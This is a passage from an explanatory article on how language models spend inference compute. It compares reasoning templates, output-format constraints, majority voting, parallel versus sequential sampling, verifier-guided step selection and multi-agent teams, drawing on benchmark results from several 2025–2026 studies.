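| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | Not given |

The gains on comparing changes are substantial. The results on locating bugs are much weaker: Opus found four more and Sonnet one fewer. Wherever Ugare and Chandra give step counts, the template made the agent take 1.4 to 2.8 times as many steps, so the gains could come from reading more code rather than from the form of the reasoning. A plain instruction to read more of the repository might have worked just as well.

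In a smaller test, Opus received all the relevant code at once and answered in a single reply, and the template still raised its score on locating bugs from 55.6% to 63.9%. Exploring more files can't explain this gain, though writing a longer answer might, and the gain is only three or four bugs.

On the 170 difficult pairs, most of the improvement came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs that differed, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%. The template therefore did more to prevent false reports of a difference than to uncover hidden differences like the one in Django. It could also support a wrong answer. On one question, the agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found.

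### Structure at equal length

Sarwar and colleagues put the structure into the training data. They split the reasoning traces from a million mathematics examples at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Each piece became a "try" block, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model added an "outcome" block summarising that piece in a sentence or two. They then trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on either the original or the structured traces.

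The structured version raised benchmark scores by up to 8.08% over the original. The summaries also made the training traces longer, but in a comparison that controlled for length, structure gained 3.66%, compared with 1.69% for the control. This suggests that structure helps beyond adding length, although the extra length may account for a good part of the gain. The summaries came from a much larger model, so the smaller models may have learned from their content as well as their form.

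Structured reasoning can also save memory, because the software can delete the scratch work once the model has written the result. Sarwar and colleagues cut the memory needed for the context by 85% on average this way, but performance on mathematics fell by 8.67%.

Asking for a short draft is simpler but less dependable. In *SEER* (2025), asking for concise reasoning shortened most models' traces, usually by a small amount. It cut gpt-oss-20b's traces by more than half on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, perhaps because the model had already been trained to follow effort settings.

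### Forced output formats

Programs often require a model to reply in JSON or XML, formats that label each piece of data so that software can read the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how such requirements affect accuracy on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles with reasoning off. Six open-weight models lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the prompt requested a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2.

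Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it, which is called constrained decoding. This enforcement was not the main cause of the losses. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and in 36 of them the request in the prompt was enough to produce one. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that enforcement improves results when the prompt asks for the same format that the software enforces. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.4-nano, whose mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML.

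A format lowers accuracy most when it leaves the model no room to reason before answering. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested a mode that forces the model to reply with a function call, a structured request to another program. The models wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them, and accuracy fell to 10%.

Lee and colleagues found that letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer, either by turning reasoning on or by making a second call, recovered most of the lost accuracy on reasoning tasks. Turning reasoning on did not help with essays and other writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points with reasoning off and 8.4 with it on. Using a second call for the formatting reduced those losses to 0.5 and 2.6 points.

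### The arithmetic of majority voting

A user can also leave the trace alone, sample several answers and take a majority vote, a method that researchers call self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five attempts are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

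At 40% accuracy, the same five votes give 32%. More votes move each result further in the same direction, to about 95% and 5% with 65 votes.

With more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other, even without a majority. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and no two wrong answers ever match, a vote among five attempts is right about 71% of the time. How much voting helps therefore depends on how often wrong answers agree.

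*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared one attempt with a vote among 64 on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one of the study's two small models and on 65.7% for the other, according to Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. These percentages do not show how much the total score changed, because a drop from 5% to zero on a question counts the same as a drop from 40% to zero.

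Althoubi examined whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 1,171 questions eight times each, with reasoning on and with it off. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers match. If six runs on the algebra problem are wrong, and four answer 0 while the other two each give a different answer, that chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40%.

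Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. This makes voting less useful on questions a model usually gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions with fewer than half the attempts right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

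On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Across all eight models in the study, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models used reasoning. Reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, so they gained only 1.1 points while using eight times the tokens.

Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tried. Choosing the shortest of several answers may be more useful. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) found that this matched or beat voting, and a user who runs the attempts at the same time could stop the rest as soon as the first one finishes.

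### One long run or several shorter ones

A fair comparison gives one long run and several shorter ones the same total number of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested six Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one run that could use the whole token allowance with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it, and scored the ten runs by pass@10.

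| Benchmark | Total allowance | One run | Ten runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million tokens | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

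On the three benchmarks where models work with tools over many steps, splitting the allowance across several runs helped only when the allowance was very large. With a smaller allowance, each run ended before it could get far enough. This agrees with the theory that serial tasks need depth. The newer models also benefited less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten runs, though the test had only 12 problems.

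The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam is in pass@10, and a majority vote among the ten runs might score well below that. The runs also had equal token allowances but did not necessarily use equal numbers of tokens, because McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when it kept submitting the same answer. Without feedback, 98% of runs on this benchmark ended that way and only 2% ran out of tokens, so one long run often left part of its allowance unused.

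*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning on to eight attempts with reasoning off, using public tests to choose among the eight programs. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, the two approaches scored within 0.2 points of each other, but the single attempt took about 2.3 times as much time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times faster. On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate for similar time and energy. Many quick attempts can therefore replace one long reasoning trace on some programming tasks if reliable tests are available.

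Repeated attempts can't replace a written chain of thought on strictly serial work. On Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, majority voting did much worse than a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens.

A user can also spend the tokens on successive attempts, each building on the last. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that independent attempts beat successive ones on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. They tested three explanations. Applying the same voting rule to both kinds of attempt did not close the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the longer input was probably not the cause. The most likely cause was that models explored less once they had seen an earlier answer. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave nearly the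 same faulty argument twice in a row, answering 147 both times instead of 735.

However, Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens. Models wrote much shorter traces when they could see an earlier answer, so the successive attempts also used less computation. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched tokens and found the opposite, with successive refinement beating parallel voting in 95.6% of their configurations. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) also matched tokens but found that independent attempts did better. In one comparison, having the model criticise and rewrite its answer scored 72.0%, while voting with the same number of tokens scored 78.3%. This last study used models of only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether either result applies to current leading models.

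The best split may also lie somewhere between many short traces and a few long ones. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) varied the number and length of traces within a fixed token budget and found that accuracy depended strongly on the combination and did not improve steadily in either direction. Training can also make parallel traces more useful. *ParaThinker* (2025) trained small models to reason along several paths and combine them into one answer. This method scored 4.3 points higher than majority voting with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points higher with 7 billion.

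### Voting with a separately trained verifier

Voting can't select the right answer if few attempts reach it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses two trained models to guide each step, with the aim of improving the attempts themselves. One is a verifier that estimates the probability V that a proposed step is correct. The other estimates the probability Q that continuing from that step will lead to the right answer. To train the second model, the researchers had the generator continue each partial solution ten times and recorded how often it succeeded.

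The generator proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α,

where α sets how strongly the scores guide the choice. Suppose one step has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.6, and another has V = 0.95 and Q = 0.9. With α = 1, the system accepts them 54% and 86% of the time. With α = 10, it accepts them 0.2% and 21% of the time, so the second step is about 100 times as likely to pass. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

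The generator in the main test was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both scoring models had 7 billion parameters. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over five benchmarks, while the token and computation figures are for one question from MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
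| Vote among 5 | 53.0% | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Vote among 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by the verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Verifier-guided, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

Guidance added 6.9 points over a plain vote with almost the same number of generated tokens. But it took 6.5 times as much computation, because scoring a step with a 7-billion-parameter model takes more computation than writing it with a much smaller one. The same computation would be enough for a vote among about 160 ordinary attempts, which the table doesn't include. In a smaller test on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, Fadeeva and colleagues compared methods by computation, and guidance was among the best at nearly every level.

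Relying too heavily on the verifier can lower scores. A search that always kept the steps with the highest V averaged 46.0%, less than a single unguided attempt. One reason is that a step can be correct without making progress, for example by restating the problem. Choosing steps partly at random keeps the solutions varied, so one misleading score is less likely to ruin them all. These generators did not produce long reasoning traces, and a reasoning model may gain less because it already corrects some of its own steps.

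### Teams of agents

Instead of making parallel attempts at the same problem, agents can work as a team and divide it up. DeepSeek tested this with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A lead agent creates teammates and gives each a task. All of them edit the same copy of the repository, message one another and share a task board. The lead then reviews and tests the combined work.

DeepSeek trained the model for this role with a reward for completing the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. The penalty depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If the lead plans for 10 minutes, two teammates work in parallel for 30 and 20 minutes, and the lead combines the results in 5 minutes, the delay is 45 minutes, although the agents worked for 65 minutes in total. The penalty therefore favours parallel work.

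ProgramBench tests whether agents can write whole programs. DeepSeek used 172 of its tasks and counted a run as successful if it scored at least 95%. FrontierSWE v2 consists of long software-engineering tasks and reports an average score.

| Benchmark | Time limit | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| | 8 hours | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.5% | 13.5% |
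| | 20 hours | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The team scored higher at every time limit. With up to three runs per task, its 9.6-point lead on ProgramBench is probably too large to be chance, but its 0.8-point lead at one hour could easily be chance.

The comparison gave the team and the single agent equal time but not equal tokens. Three agents working for eight hours can use about three times as many tokens as one, so the result shows that a team can get more done before a deadline, not that it uses computation more efficiently. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary. It also compared the best team configuration it had observed with the best single-agent baseline available. If it tried more team configurations than single-agent ones, selecting the best of each would favour the team.

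To compare a team with single agents at equal cost, researchers could run several single agents independently, give them as many tokens in total as the team, and use an external check to choose among their programs. If the team still did better, dividing the work would be the more likely explanation. If it didn't, a user without a deadline could get the same benefit from repeated attempts, without having to coordinate agents.
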